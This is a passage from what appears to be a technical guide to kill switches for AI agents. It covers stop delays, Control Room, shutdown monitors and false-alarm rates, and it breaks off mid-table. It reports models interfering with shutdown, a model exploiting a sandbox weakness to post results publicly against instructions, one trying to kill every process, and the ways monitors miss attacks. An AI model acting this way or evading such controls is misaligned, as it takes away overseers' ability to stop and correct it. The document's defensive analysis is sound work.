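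### Why a precise stop needs separate identities

A stop command can only be as precise as the identifiers available to it. Perez recounts that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. A company that can't tell its agents apart would likewise have to stop all of them to stop one.

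MuleSoft's four scopes show which identifiers an operator needs:

| Scope of the stop | Identifier it needs | Effect on the invoice work |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The individual call | The gateway blocks one draft and the agent carries on |
| Session | The session | This run ends and others continue |
| Agent instance | The particular copy of the agent | Every session of that copy ends |
| Tenant | The company's area on the platform | All the company's agents there stop |

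Suppose ten copies of the invoice agent log in through one service account, which is an account for a program instead of a person. One copy starts drafting payments to the wrong suppliers. The accounting system records the same account name on every draft, so its log doesn't show which copy is at fault. Disabling the account stops all ten copies, but leaving it active during the investigation lets the faulty one continue. Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga made a related point about CrowdStrike's product in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, saying that the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop.

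Shared accounts are probably common. TechRadar's *Okta unveils new framework to secure and protect enterprise AI agents* reports that only one organisation in five treats agents as having their own identities. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), most organisations use service accounts for programs that need to log in, and developers often leave long-lived passwords for these accounts in configuration files and give the accounts permissions that nobody reviews. Agents add to the risk because they can pass work to other agents.

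If the agent uses the clerk's own account, disabling that account also locks out the clerk, who may be the person best able to identify the wrong drafts. The security team may hesitate to disable it, because a mistaken stop would interrupt the clerk's work. Until someone does, the agent can do anything the clerk can do, and its actions appear in the records as the clerk's.

The solution is to issue a separate credential for each session. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends recording the agent instance, its operator, the person or process that authorised it, its tools, and its permissions and how long they last. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* would add the agent's budget and the network destinations it may reach. For the invoice agent, the record might name copy 7, Friday's session and the clerk who started it. An operator could then stop that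 session, every session of copy 7, or every session the clerk started.

As with cumulative limits, this works only if the agent can't choose its own identifiers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for credentials that an agent can't transfer, and for cloud platforms to tie credentials to the environment where the agent should run. MuleSoft's gateway reads the agent's identifier from a token it has already verified, then looks for an exact match in the list of blocked agents. A single mistyped character in an entry added by hand would therefore leave the agent running. A company using agents has to set up these identifiers before an incident, because it can't add them to sessions already sharing an account.

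Stopping a session is also different from removing the agent's identity. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that an identity may keep its registration and trusted connections after its access is revoked, so an attacker could revive it. The invoice agent needs its identity again next week, so after an ordinary fault the company should end the session and keep the registration. If an attacker has taken over the agent, the company should delete the identity everywhere. That can require deleting it from several systems separately, since deleting an agent in Okta doesn't delete it from the service where it was built.

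### Agents that the switch does not reach

**Some agents have no entry in any register.** An employee may install an agent on a laptop and connect it to work systems without telling anyone. An operator can't select that agent by name to stop it, and may learn of it only when something goes wrong. *AI Identity* (2026) cites advice to keep an authoritative register with a named owner for every identity. Such a register helps with the agents people declare, but the company has to search for the rest.

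CrowdStrike's software looks for agents on the computers where it runs and can shut down unapproved ones, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike launches Falcon Guardian to police AI agents at the endpoint* (2026). Releasebot reports that Okta added a connection to CrowdStrike's device data in November so that its customers could see such agents and their owners. Neither product can search a personal laptop that lacks the monitoring software. CrowdStrike listed agent discovery on Linux and cloud systems, where many company agents run, as "coming soon". A company can rely less on searching if its services refuse unregistered agents, though an agent that uses an employee's login may still get through.

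**Copies can run on other machines.** CrowdStrike's relaunch block applies to the chosen machine or group, so it wouldn't stop a copy that somebody starts elsewhere. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) makes the same point about powerful systems in general, which run across many computers and can't be shut down by unplugging one. Withdrawing credentials can stop all the copies from using the company's services if the operator knows every credential they hold. Tying credentials to one environment also helps, because a copy running elsewhere can't use them.

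**Calls to a locally run model don't pass through the model gateway.** If an agent runs on an open-weight model on an employee's own computer, blocking outside model providers has no effect on it, and the operator has to rely on the other four cuts. CrowdStrike has a tool that finds language models and tool servers on employees' computers, including developers' machines, so the operator can at least see where a cut at the model gateway won't work.

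**Sub-agents may have credentials of their own.** *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a design in which revoking a credential also invalidates every credential derived from it, down a chain of sub-agents. But if the invoice agent sends foreign invoices to a currency agent with its own service account, revoking the invoice agent's credential leaves the currency agent running, because the currency agent's credential wasn't derived from it. The gateway therefore needs to record which session each piece of work belongs to, so that one command can stop all of a session's work.

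Stopping a session is harder when it shares an agent with other work. If the currency agent also works for the sales team, stopping it would interrupt sales, but leaving it running would let it continue the invoice work. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes VERA, a system that lets a shared agent keep its access while at least one independent authorisation remains valid. Zhu and Wang add a condition to prevent the agent from continuing to use authority from the stopped session.

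In their design, each piece of work has a record of the smallest sets of authorisations that would permit it, and of the set it is using. Let A be the invoice session's authorisation and B the sales team's:

| Work by the currency agent | Sets that would permit it | After the operator revokes A |
|---|---|---|
| Converting a supplier's invoice | {A} | It must end |
| Updating an exchange-rate table that either team may request | {A}, {B} | It may continue under {B} |
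| Combining invoice and sales figures | {A, B} | It must end |

If the exchange-rate update was using {A}, the system has to switch it to {B} in one indivisible step, so that it never continues under the revoked authorisation. Zhu and Wang's guarantees cover only services that have joined the scheme. If a service can neither block an agent's work nor report on it, their system labels the result "indeterminate" and doesn't treat the work as stopped.

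When another party operates the agent, the company usually controls only its own services and network. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) tests whether a defender can halt an attacking agent by placing a signal in the environment where the agent works. Without a signal, 92.7% of attacks by agents using Grok-4.3 and 37.8% by agents using GPT-5.2 ran to completion. AutoGuard, one method of producing the signal, had a success rate of 98.11% with Grok-4.3 in one set-up and 82.76% with GPT-5.2 in another. These results apply to models with safety training. The method depends on the model's reaction to the signal, so it can supplement an enforced cutoff but can't replace one.

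### Keeping the stop path out of the agent's reach

The agent must not be able to write to any part of the stop path. This path includes the operator's console and login, the list of stopped agents, the component that enforces the list, and every system that carries the command between them. It also includes the control that restores a stopped agent, since an agent that could use this control could undo its own stop.

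An agent can break this rule without a hostile purpose. If the invoice agent could edit the folder that holds the gateway's settings, it might delete the list of stopped agents while tidying up old files. Perez also cites controlled experiments in which some advanced models interfered with attempts to shut them down, so operators can't assume that an agent will leave the stop path alone. Perez argues for external controls that work without the agent's cooperation.

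An agent that can't change the gateway's settings directly might still do so indirectly, by submitting a request that another program carries out automatically, writing code that the gateway later runs, or passing a task to a sub-agent with wider permissions. A company that uses agents to maintain its own login system or network has to be especially careful, because the permissions those agents need may include control of their own kill switch.

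Some designs move the control off the agent's machine. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes NVIDIA Sentry, a hardware design that monitors agents from a part of the system separate from the host, so an agent that takes over the host shouldn't be able to control the monitor. NVIDIA says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds of an attempt to leave its boundary. Separate hardware protects the component that cuts off the agent, but the operator's login still needs separate protection.

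A company can check much of this before it relies on the switch. A tester can use the agent's own credentials to try to edit the list of stopped agents, change the gateway's settings, reach the operator's console and restore a stopped session. Each attempt should fail. The tester should then repeat the attempts through every sub-agent and automated process that the agent can send work to.

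## How quickly and reliably a stop command arrives

An operator gives a stop command in one place, but dozens or hundreds of gateways, login services and model servers may have to act on it. The agent keeps working until the command reaches the ones it uses. The stop delay is the time from the command to the last action the session can start. If r is the agent's rate in calls per second and D is the stop delay in seconds, then

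extra calls = r × D

Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, uses this calculation to explain why delays that were harmless with people matter with agents. A person makes about one request a second, so they can make some 60 requests during a one-minute delay. An agent making 100 calls a second can make 6,000.

### Four ways to pass on a decision

The gateway can check with the central service before every call. A stop then applies to the next call the gateway checks, with a delay little longer than the command takes to cross the network. Oswal and Cadeddu's kill switch works this way. The drawbacks are an extra wait on every call and a heavy load on the central service, which would have to handle about 167 checks a second for a thousand invoice agents.

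Polling reduces that load. The gateway fetches the current list of stopped sessions every P seconds and relies on its own copy in between. If a command reaches the centre just after a poll, the gateway won't receive it until the next one, so

D ≤ P + n

where n is the network time. The average delay is about half of P, plus n. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a prototype that issues short-lived credentials for changes to cloud systems and polls every five seconds. With that interval, the formula gives a delay of about 2.5 seconds on average and five seconds at most, plus the network time.

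When there are several enforcement points, the average delay for one of them understates how long the agent can keep working, because the agent can use whichever one receives the command last. The prototype ran three copies of the broker. If N copies each poll every P seconds at unrelated moments, the last one receives the command after an average of P × N ÷ (N + 1) seconds. With a five-second polling interval, that is 3.75 seconds for three copies and about 4.95 seconds for a hundred.

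With pushing, the centre sends each command to every gateway immediately. The delay is only the network time if the message arrives, but has no upper limit if it doesn't. Parakhin, an engineer at Okta, says that when a recipient is offline, the centre can either wait for a confirmation, which hangs the whole process, or carry on while the missing recipient still accepts the agent's calls.

The usual solution is a heartbeat, a regular message that confirms the connection works. The gateway refuses all calls after H seconds without one, which limits the delay to roughly H. Each heartbeat should include the number of the latest command. Otherwise a gateway that missed one stop message would keep receiving heartbeats and never detect the loss.

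The gateway can also cache approvals, which means storing each "yes" from the centre and reusing it for T seconds. A stop may then have to wait for the stored approval to run out:

D ≤ T + n

Parakhin points out that a token is also a cached approval, since it records a permission that existed when the issuer signed it. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) considers tokens that last about five minutes before the agent has to get new ones. That lifetime would allow the invoice agent 50 more calls after a stop.

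The table leaves out network time, except for pushing, where it is the whole delay. The five seconds there come from Parakhin's simulation.

| Method | Example | Worst-case stop delay | Extra calls, invoice agent | Extra calls at 100 a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask at every call | No stored answers | Close to zero | At most 1 | A few |
| Push | Message takes 5 seconds | 5 seconds | 1 | 500 |
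| Poll | Every 5 seconds | 5 seconds | 1 | 500 |
| Cache approvals | 35 seconds | 35 seconds | 6 | 3,500 |
| Cache approvals | 5-minute tokens | 5 minutes | 50 | 30,000 |

Delays add up when one stored approval is used to obtain another. The brokers in *Sovereign Execution Broker* stop issuing credentials within about five seconds, but credentials already issued for Amazon's cloud last 15 minutes, the shortest period Amazon allows. Someone who stole one just before the stop could use it for that long, although only for the kind of change it covers. The design reduces this risk by making requests through a proxy, so the agent never holds the credential.

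Parakhin proposes limiting each permission by number of calls as well as by time. After n calls, the agent needs a new permission, which a stopped agent can't get. In the simulation, an agent making 100 calls a second made 6,000 unauthorised calls with a 60-second permission but only 50 with a 50-call permission. No real system was involved, so these results only confirm the arithmetic. The limit applies to each permission separately, so an agent with ten 50-call permissions could make 500 calls.

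The invoice agent would take five minutes to use up fifty calls, so a permission also needs a time limit, like the one on AgentCap's tokens. The agent can then make at most r × T or n extra calls, whichever is smaller.

### OpenAI's Control Room

OpenAI's *Control Room*, a post of 9 November 2026, describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and can stop them. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out the sequence:

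1. A researcher starts a job, such as a training experiment or an evaluation. The job's code registers with Control Room, requests an identifier and names an approved safety case, which is a documented argument that the job is safe enough to run.
2. Control Room records the job and returns the identifier.
3. The job attaches the identifier to every request for model output.
4. The inference engine, which runs the model, asks Control Room whether the job may continue.
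5. If the answer is yes, the engine generates the output and returns it to the job.
6. When a person or a monitoring program orders a stop, Control Room marks the identifier as stopped.
7. The job can still ask for output, but the next authorisation check fails and the engine refuses.

According to Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, OpenAI requires a safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. Raj writes that OpenAI put the check in the inference engines because many teams write the code for research jobs and change it often, whereas all model output passes through a few uniform routes. Having few routes to cover makes it much easier to meet Anderson's requirement that the check always be invoked.

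OpenAI says a job can no longer make progress within 35 seconds of Control Room receiving an instruction. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* quotes the company as saying that the delay comes from a caching layer, which it needs to handle the volume of requests.

With the same delay, the invoice agent could make about six more calls before it stopped, for example one just as the command went out and others 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30 seconds later. That is normally enough to process two invoices. If all six calls drafted payments at the ceiling, they would add £30,000 to the approval queue. An agent making two calls a second could make 70 more, and one making 100 a second could make 3,500.

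These calculations assume one tool call per model response. Control Room limits requests for model output, so an agent with ten tool calls in each response could make 60 calls from six responses.

Like any cut in model access, a stop leaves the job's own code running. That code can still finish tool calls it has already received, run scripts, or switch to a model outside OpenAI's systems if it can reach one. Network restrictions therefore matter too. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI had disconnected its models from the internet when it resumed training on 1 October.

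Control Room covers all research jobs that use model output, including training, evaluation and data processing, but not the models that serve customers. According to Raj, OpenAI has separate systems for taking those deployments down. Taking one down would presumably affect every customer using it. The Insider reports that OpenAI also continually looks for research models running outside Control Room. A job on an engine that skipped the check would have no identifier for a stop command to target.

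CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not published independent tests under different operating conditions, the number of jobs it has stopped, or how many of those stops followed false alerts. Without such tests, outsiders can't tell whether the 35-second maximum holds under heavy load, when the caching layer matters most.

An incident in September showed why OpenAI needed a more reliable way to stop its models. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that a research model reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its internet restrictions. The monitoring system detected this and a reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run "did not stop automatically as expected". Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. The invoice agent could make 1,500 calls in that time.

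A faster switch would not have shortened the part of the delay that came from confusion over whether the run should have stopped. The 35 seconds start only when the instruction reaches Control Room, while OpenAI allows its teams up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before it expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero. Parakhin's formulas suggest that it can get close, but it can't reach zero because messages take time to cross a network. OpenAI could push each stop to the engines as soon as it is issued and keep the expiry of cached approvals as a backup. Most stops would then take effect almost immediately, and a lost message would delay a stop by at most 35 seconds.

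### When the central service is unreachable

If a fault or an attacker takes Control Room down, the engines reject every request until it recovers, according to The Indian Express. The Insider reports that, at the time of the announcement, the rule applied to research on OpenAI's most advanced models and was due to reach the rest within days.

Failing closed is highly disruptive in a research organisation, where one fault can halt every experiment, but it only delays some payments for the invoice agent. If the gateway fails open during a 20-minute outage of the stop service, the agent can make 200 calls with no way to stop it through the gateway. The intent policy would still apply if the gateway keeps its own copy, but 200 drafts at the ceiling would total £1 million.

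Whether a system fails open or closed also determines what an attacker gains by disabling the centre. If it fails open, an attacker who controls an agent can keep it running by cutting the gateway off. If it fails closed, the same attack stops every agent, which helps an attacker who wants to disrupt the company. For payments, a day of disruption is usually easier to repair than a day of fraud. The balance is different for an agent that defends a network, because if it fails closed, disabling the centre also disables the defence.

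A company doesn't have to make the same choice for every action. *Sovereign Execution Broker* applies its strict fail-closed rule at its higher assurance levels. The invoice gateway could let the agent keep reading purchase orders during an outage but refuse all new drafts. Reading still carries some risk if the agent can send the data elsewhere, so the exception should cover only records whose exposure would do little harm.

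Short outages of the centre need not interrupt agents' work. Suppose the gateway polls the centre every P seconds but may rely on each answer for a longer time, T, before it refuses calls. A stop normally takes effect within P seconds. If the centre goes down, work continues for at least T − P seconds, because the latest answer is never more than P seconds old. During the outage, a stop may take up to T seconds to take effect, ignoring network time.

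With P at 5 seconds and T at 35, a normal stop takes up to 5 seconds, an outage shorter than 30 seconds does not interrupt the agent, and an agent can make at most about six calls after a stop command fails to arrive. *Sovereign Execution Broker* sets both values to 5 seconds, so a single missed poll makes a broker refuse requests. A longer T would let agents work through more interruptions but leave the operator unable to stop them for longer.

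### Rules that the gateway evaluates itself

ServiceNow, which sells software for managing companies' internal work, takes a different approach in its AI Control Tower. An administrator writes policies centrally, and the system pushes them in bundles to every enforcement point. Each enforcement point applies its own copy without contacting the centre, except when a rule needs information from elsewhere. For the invoice agents, the £5,000 ceiling could be checked locally, but a combined limit across ten copies of the agent would need a shared total.

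The kill switch is one of these policies. An administrator can block a single session, device, agent or model, or everything at once. ServiceNow released the first version in September 2026.

| | Control Room | ServiceNow |
|---|---|---|
| Where the check happens | At the central service, with cached approvals | At the enforcement point, using its own copy of the policies |
| How a stop takes effect | Cached approvals run out and the next check fails | A new policy reaches the enforcement point |
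| Stop delay | Up to 35 seconds | The time the policy takes to reach the last enforcement point |
| What a stop covers | One job, on every model it uses | A session, device, agent, model or everything |
| If the centre is unreachable | Engines refuse all requests | Local rules can still work, but new stops can't arrive |

Local evaluation is faster for ordinary calls and lets work continue during an outage. But an enforcement point that loses its connection could keep applying an old bundle that still allows the agent. To prevent this, bundles need a maximum age, after which the enforcement point refuses calls. A company considering the product should ask ServiceNow how long a bundle takes to reach every enforcement point, and what happens if one stops receiving them.

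ServiceNow presents the shared mechanism as an advantage because stop commands follow the same route and leave the same audit records as other policies. Routine updates also use that route every day, so a fault is likely to show up before an emergency. But a single fault could block both the policy update that would contain an agent and the command that would stop it.

### Protecting the centre

Central services fail, often because of an ordinary change. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025) describes a faulty update to a group of servers that mainly managed low-priority work but also managed some models in public use. The fault disrupted one model for about 20 minutes and ChatGPT's search for about 35. A stop service should therefore run on its own servers and shouldn't depend on a login system or network that an operator might have to shut down.

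A system that pushes changes everywhere can spread mistakes just as widely. Unleash, which sells software for switching features on and off, cites two outages in 2025. Google Cloud went down worldwide after a routine change, and Cloudflare, which carries much of the web's traffic, had five hours of downtime after a configuration update. Unleash concludes that companies need switches to turn off faulty changes quickly. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but Cloudflare did promise to add more such switches.

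Engineers usually limit such mistakes by sending a change to a few machines first. That is sensible for a new policy but too slow for a stop command. If both travel by the same route, the system has to send stops everywhere immediately and ordinary updates in stages. A command to stop everything needs extra protection, because a mistaken one would also take effect everywhere at once.

Running several copies of the central service protects against the failure of one machine. If three copies were each down 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, all three would be down together only one millionth of the time. But copies often fail for related reasons, such as a faulty update installed on all of them, so the company should update one copy at a time and keep the copies in separate locations.

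The copies also have to agree. If one records a stop and another hasn't yet received it, a gateway that asks the second copy will let the agent continue. With N copies, the service can wait for w of them to record a stop before confirming it, and each gateway can ask q of them, where

w + q > N

With three copies, w and q can both be two. Any two copies the gateway queries then include at least one that has recorded the stop, and the gateway refuses the call if it finds a stop in either. The system keeps working with one copy down, but each check requires two queries.

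A central service is also a valuable target. An attacker who controls it could halt every agent in the company, or approve requests from an agent that an operator has stopped. Gateways should accept only signed commands and check each command's number, so that an attacker can't forge a command or replay an old approval. An attacker who can't forge commands may still be able to block them, and only an expiry time can limit what the attacker gains. The session's time limit is the final backup. If every message failed, the invoice agent would still lose its access when its 30-minute session ended, provided its credentials expired at the same time.

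### Timed drills

A company can use a drill to check the delay predicted by the formulas. It can run a harmless session that makes calls to a test account at a known rate, issue a stop, and find the last call the account received. The time of that call has to come from the receiving system's log, because the status shown to the operator may be wrong. Sanjeet (2025), a user of Microsoft's hosted OpenAI models, reported on a support forum that a background job marked as cancelled appeared as completed a few minutes later, with its full response available. A volunteer moderator replied that this was a known limitation.

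One successful drill is weak evidence about the worst case. With a 35-second cache, a stop issued at a random moment has a one in ten chance of taking more than 31.5 seconds. The company would need 22 random drills for a 90% chance of seeing such a delay, since 1 − 0.9²² is about 0.90. A quicker test is to issue the command just after the gateway renews its approval, when the delay should be longest. The company should also run drills at the busiest time of day, when messages and checks are most likely to be slow.

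A drill needs a target that suits the agent's speed. arc42's *Governance Policy Enforcement*, a sample requirement from a software design project, requires new policies to reach all enforcement points within 15 minutes and at least 99.5% of requests to be checked against the active policies. The invoice agent could make 150 calls in those 15 minutes, half of its 300-call session. The 99.5% target would allow one or two calls per session to go unchecked. A more suitable target for this agent would be at most six calls after a stop and no unchecked calls.

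Other drills should test failures. The company can disconnect one gateway and confirm that it refuses calls once its stored answers expire, then shut down one copy of the central service and confirm that stops still work. When that copy returns, it must fetch the stops it missed before it answers any gateway. At least one drill should start with a test alert and follow it through to the refused call, because in OpenAI's September incident the alert worked but the stop that should have followed did not.

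## Who or what decides to stop a session

A stop command may arrive within seconds, but someone or something first has to notice a problem and decide to act. Until the session ends, the agent can keep working for

detection delay + decision delay + stop delay

In OpenAI's September incident, no one shut the run down until about two and a half hours after the monitor raised an alert. The length of the first two delays depends mostly on what triggers the kill switch, which can be a fixed rule, an automated monitor's judgement or a person's decision.

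| Trigger | Typical delay | Usual errors | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Under a second after the agent crosses the line | Stops unusual but legitimate work; misses harm that stays within the limits | Actions the task never needs; totals such as calls or money |
| Monitor's judgement | Under a second to about half an hour | False alarms; missed attacks | Harm that becomes visible only over many calls |
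| Human decision | Minutes to hours | Late or absent reviewers; approval without a proper look | Doubtful cases; stops that would disrupt other work |

### Fixed rules

In *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, Hemingway (2026) tested several fixed rules, including a step limit, a spending ceiling and a "pattern breaker" for agents stuck in a loop. The gateway can apply such a rule before the next call, so there is almost no delay.

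A fixed rule for ending sessions works best when attempting an action is strong evidence of trouble. The invoice agent, for example, never needs to change a supplier's bank details. The intent policy already refuses that call, but the company could also end the session, because an agent that tries it has probably acted on something it read and should have ignored. If the attempt was an innocent mistake, the clerk only has to start the run again.

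Rules based on patterns are harder to write. The invoice agent repeats the same three calls up to 100 times, so a loop breaker that checked only tool names would stop every normal run. It would also have to compare invoice numbers. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a monitor that learned its rules from recorded runs and measured how often an agent looped. The monitor worked well on the programming agent SWE-agent but stopped too many runs on a set of retail tasks, where its categories were too coarse to separate different kinds of failure.

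Some products combine a fixed threshold with a judgement. According to TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents*, Trust3 AI sells a switch that can stop an agent automatically when its security score falls too low. The score may be inaccurate even though the threshold is exact, so a buyer should ask about the score's error rates, as with any other monitor.

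### OpenAI's session-pausing monitor

A monitor can consider a whole series of actions, including ones that no single rule forbids. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) explains why the company added a monitor for a research model designed to work alone for long periods. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one test, it was told to post results only to Slack, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted them on a public website. In another, it got past a security check through a series of steps that could each look acceptable.

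OpenAI paused access to the model, trained it to remember instructions better over long runs, and restored limited access with a new monitor. The monitor reviews the session as a whole for signs that the model is bypassing a user's restriction or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. It gave no figures, and a replay doesn't always reproduce the original behaviour, so a detection rate can't be calculated from this test. The severity rating is also debatable. In one missed case, the model tried to end every process it was allowed to end on its machine, and failed only because the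 command timed out.

OpenAI said it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. It had made the first version deliberately conservative and was still reducing unnecessary interruptions. The user who reviews an alarm also wants the task finished, and the approvals in Yan's study suggest that this is a weakness when the alarm is serious.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

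OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a different procedure for research. Detectors read the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to a series of increasingly powerful automated investigators. These examine the model's actions, the available reasoning and the full history of the run. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of first detecting the activity.

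If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This default matters because an investigation often produces no clear answer in half an hour.

The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* says the rule stops the run when the time is up, but OpenAI's own account leaves that decision to its staff. Axios reports that OpenAI aims for fully autonomous shutdown for severe issues.

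For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the monitoring covers all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that involve tools. For the more powerful Astra, it covers every use that involves tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models, though this varies greatly with the work. The Next Web reports that OpenAI will not pass the cost on to customers.

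The main difference between the two procedures is that the July monitor pauses the session while the user reviews it, whereas the August rule lets the session continue until staff pause it. If the alert and the review each took the full half hour, the invoice agent would have finished its session before anyone reached a decision. If a monitor instead judged the session in one minute and then paused it, the agent could make only ten calls before the pause.

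An hour may be soon enough for an attack that develops over days. OpenAI says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before its models breached Hugging Face, according to Axios. However, OpenAI designed that system after learning what the attack looked like, so the next attack may be harder to detect.

Monitors also miss some attacks consistently, so running the same monitor again adds little protection against them. Axios reports a test from Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, in which the company's monitoring was tested on 40 simulated attacks over ten trials. The monitor caught eight of the attacks every time and 20 of them never. If it had caught each attack at random half the time, the chance of missing a given attack in all ten trials would have been about one in a thousand. Monitoring a model's reasoning also doesn't eliminate all misbehaviour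 and can lead the model to hide its intent, according to an earlier OpenAI finding cited by The Next Web.

### False alarms when bad sessions are rare

Suppose a company runs 10,000 sessions a day, ten of which would cause harm if not stopped. Its monitor catches 90% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad sessions | 9 | 1 | 10 |
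| Good sessions | About 100 | About 9,890 | 9,990 |

Only nine of about 109 alarms are real, or roughly one in 12. A monitor that sounds accurate, at 90% or 99%, is wrong most times it raises an alarm because good sessions far outnumber bad ones. This is an old problem in computer security. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites Axelsson's 2000 paper on it, *The base-rate fallacy and the difficulty of intrusion detection*.

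If every alarm ended a session, the company would lose about 11 good sessions for each bad one it stopped. That can still be worthwhile. Let C be the average cost of stopping a good session and H the average harm prevented by stopping a bad one. Automatic stopping pays when

9H > 100C

so H has to be more than about 11 times C. If a false stop costs £10 of a clerk's time, stopping invoice sessions automatically pays if each real stop prevents more than about £111 of harm. A few wrong payments would exceed that. If the agent is moving customer records and a false stop means £2,000 of repairs, each real stop has to prevent more than £22,000.

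Pausing lowers C, because a good session can carry on after the review. But at ten minutes each, reviewing 109 alarms a day takes about 18 hours, more than two people's full-time work. Tired reviewers who have just cleared 11 false alarms may also clear the real one by mistake.

For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09%. Current monitors have much higher rates in published tests. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tested whether three models could tell when a user needed an alert. Across test conditions, they detected between 46% and 94% of the cases that warranted one and raised false alarms in 12% to 88% of those that didn't. The result with the lowest false-alarm rate, 12%, had a detection rate of 76%. At those rates, the company would get seven or eight real alarms a day and about 1,200 false ones. Ordinary sessions may be easier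 to judge than the test cases, but each rate comes from only 50 cases, so the test could not measure a false-alarm rate between zero and 2%.

A low error rate per call can also become a high one per session. If a monitor wrongly flags a share f of calls, independently of one another, a good session of n calls gets at least one false alarm with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of calls, a full-length invoice session of 300 calls has a 95% chance of being stopped by mistake. To keep that chance at 1%, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one call in 30,000.

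*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) measured this effect with a probe, a detector that reads a model's internal activity. The probe was trained to find calls that leak information, and about 24% of the calls it flagged were real leaks. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of calls, 59% of sessions had at least one flag. The share would have been 69% if errors were independent, but flags tended to cluster in the same sessions. The paper recommends a stricter threshold, set per session, for any monitor that halts the agent.

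One monitor can both intervene automatically and alert a person, with a different threshold for each. *Automata from Agent Traces* suggests its strictest setting for automatic intervention and a balanced setting for alerts. On SWE-agent's test runs, the strictest setting produced no false alarms but caught only 11.3% of failures. The balanced setting caught 85.2%, and 86.4% of its alarms were correct. These were failures to complete a programming task, which are far more common than attacks, so a much smaller share of the balanced setting's alarms would be correct if only one session in a thousand were bad.

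Companies are often tempted to deal with false alarms by adding exceptions to the detection rules. *The Exclusion Ratchet* finds that these exceptions accumulate and persist. If the invoice monitor keeps flagging one supplier's unusual layout, an exception for that supplier stops the alarms but leaves its invoices unwatched. Each exception should therefore have an owner and an expiry date.

### Stopping the session or redirecting the agent

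False alarms and disruption are both reasons to be careful with the switch. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, a guide for policymakers from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, point out that broader stops can cause more collateral damage. Disconnecting a data centre affects far more work than disconnecting one chip. They advise looking for the least disruptive measure, or combination of measures, that will halt the incident, but accept that a broad one may be justified if an agent has escaped its environment.

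According to the Finnish technology site ETN, the security company Check Point argues that stopping an agent should be the last resort. If an outside attacker has hijacked the agent, Check Point wants a system to stop it immediately and automatically, because people can't react fast enough. But the company considers it much more common for an agent to pursue its task too single-mindedly and, when something blocks it, delete files or use a tool it shouldn't. Stopping that agent also stops its useful work, and users who lose work too often may start to bypass the security system. Check Point would instead block the dangerous action and offer the agent a safe alternative.

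In Check Point's experiments, offering an alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and agents completed almost as many tasks as they did with no protection. ETN gives no figures and notes that these were research experiments, not tests of a commercial product. Check Point has an interest in the result because it has a product for controlling agents while they run, which the company says delivers protection in under 50 milliseconds, according to Gadget's *Check Point targets agentic risks*. Companies that sell kill switches, such as CrowdStrike, have the opposite interest. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, called safe agents "a massive market opportunity", according to The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents*.

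University researchers have found similar benefits. In *Environment Steering*, Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026) tracked how data moved through an agent's session, checked it against written policies and gave the agent specific feedback when a call broke one. On the AgentDyn benchmark, no attacks succeeded, and agents completed more tasks than without any defence.

*OSGuard* (2026) shows how redirection works for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Before each action, a second model receives the user's instruction, the current state of the screen and the proposed action. It labels the action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. If it blocks the action, it explains why, and the agent proposes another from the same point. For example, the invoice agent might propose emailing a supplier about a missing order number, learn that the task doesn't include email, and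 list the invoice for the clerk instead. Each check and each new plan takes time. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) acknowledges this delay even though its guard is a fairly small model.

The quality of the guard largely determines whether the work survives. *TACT-Bench* (2026) compared two guards that block individual calls:

| | Tool-Guard | PG-Checklist |
|---|---|---|
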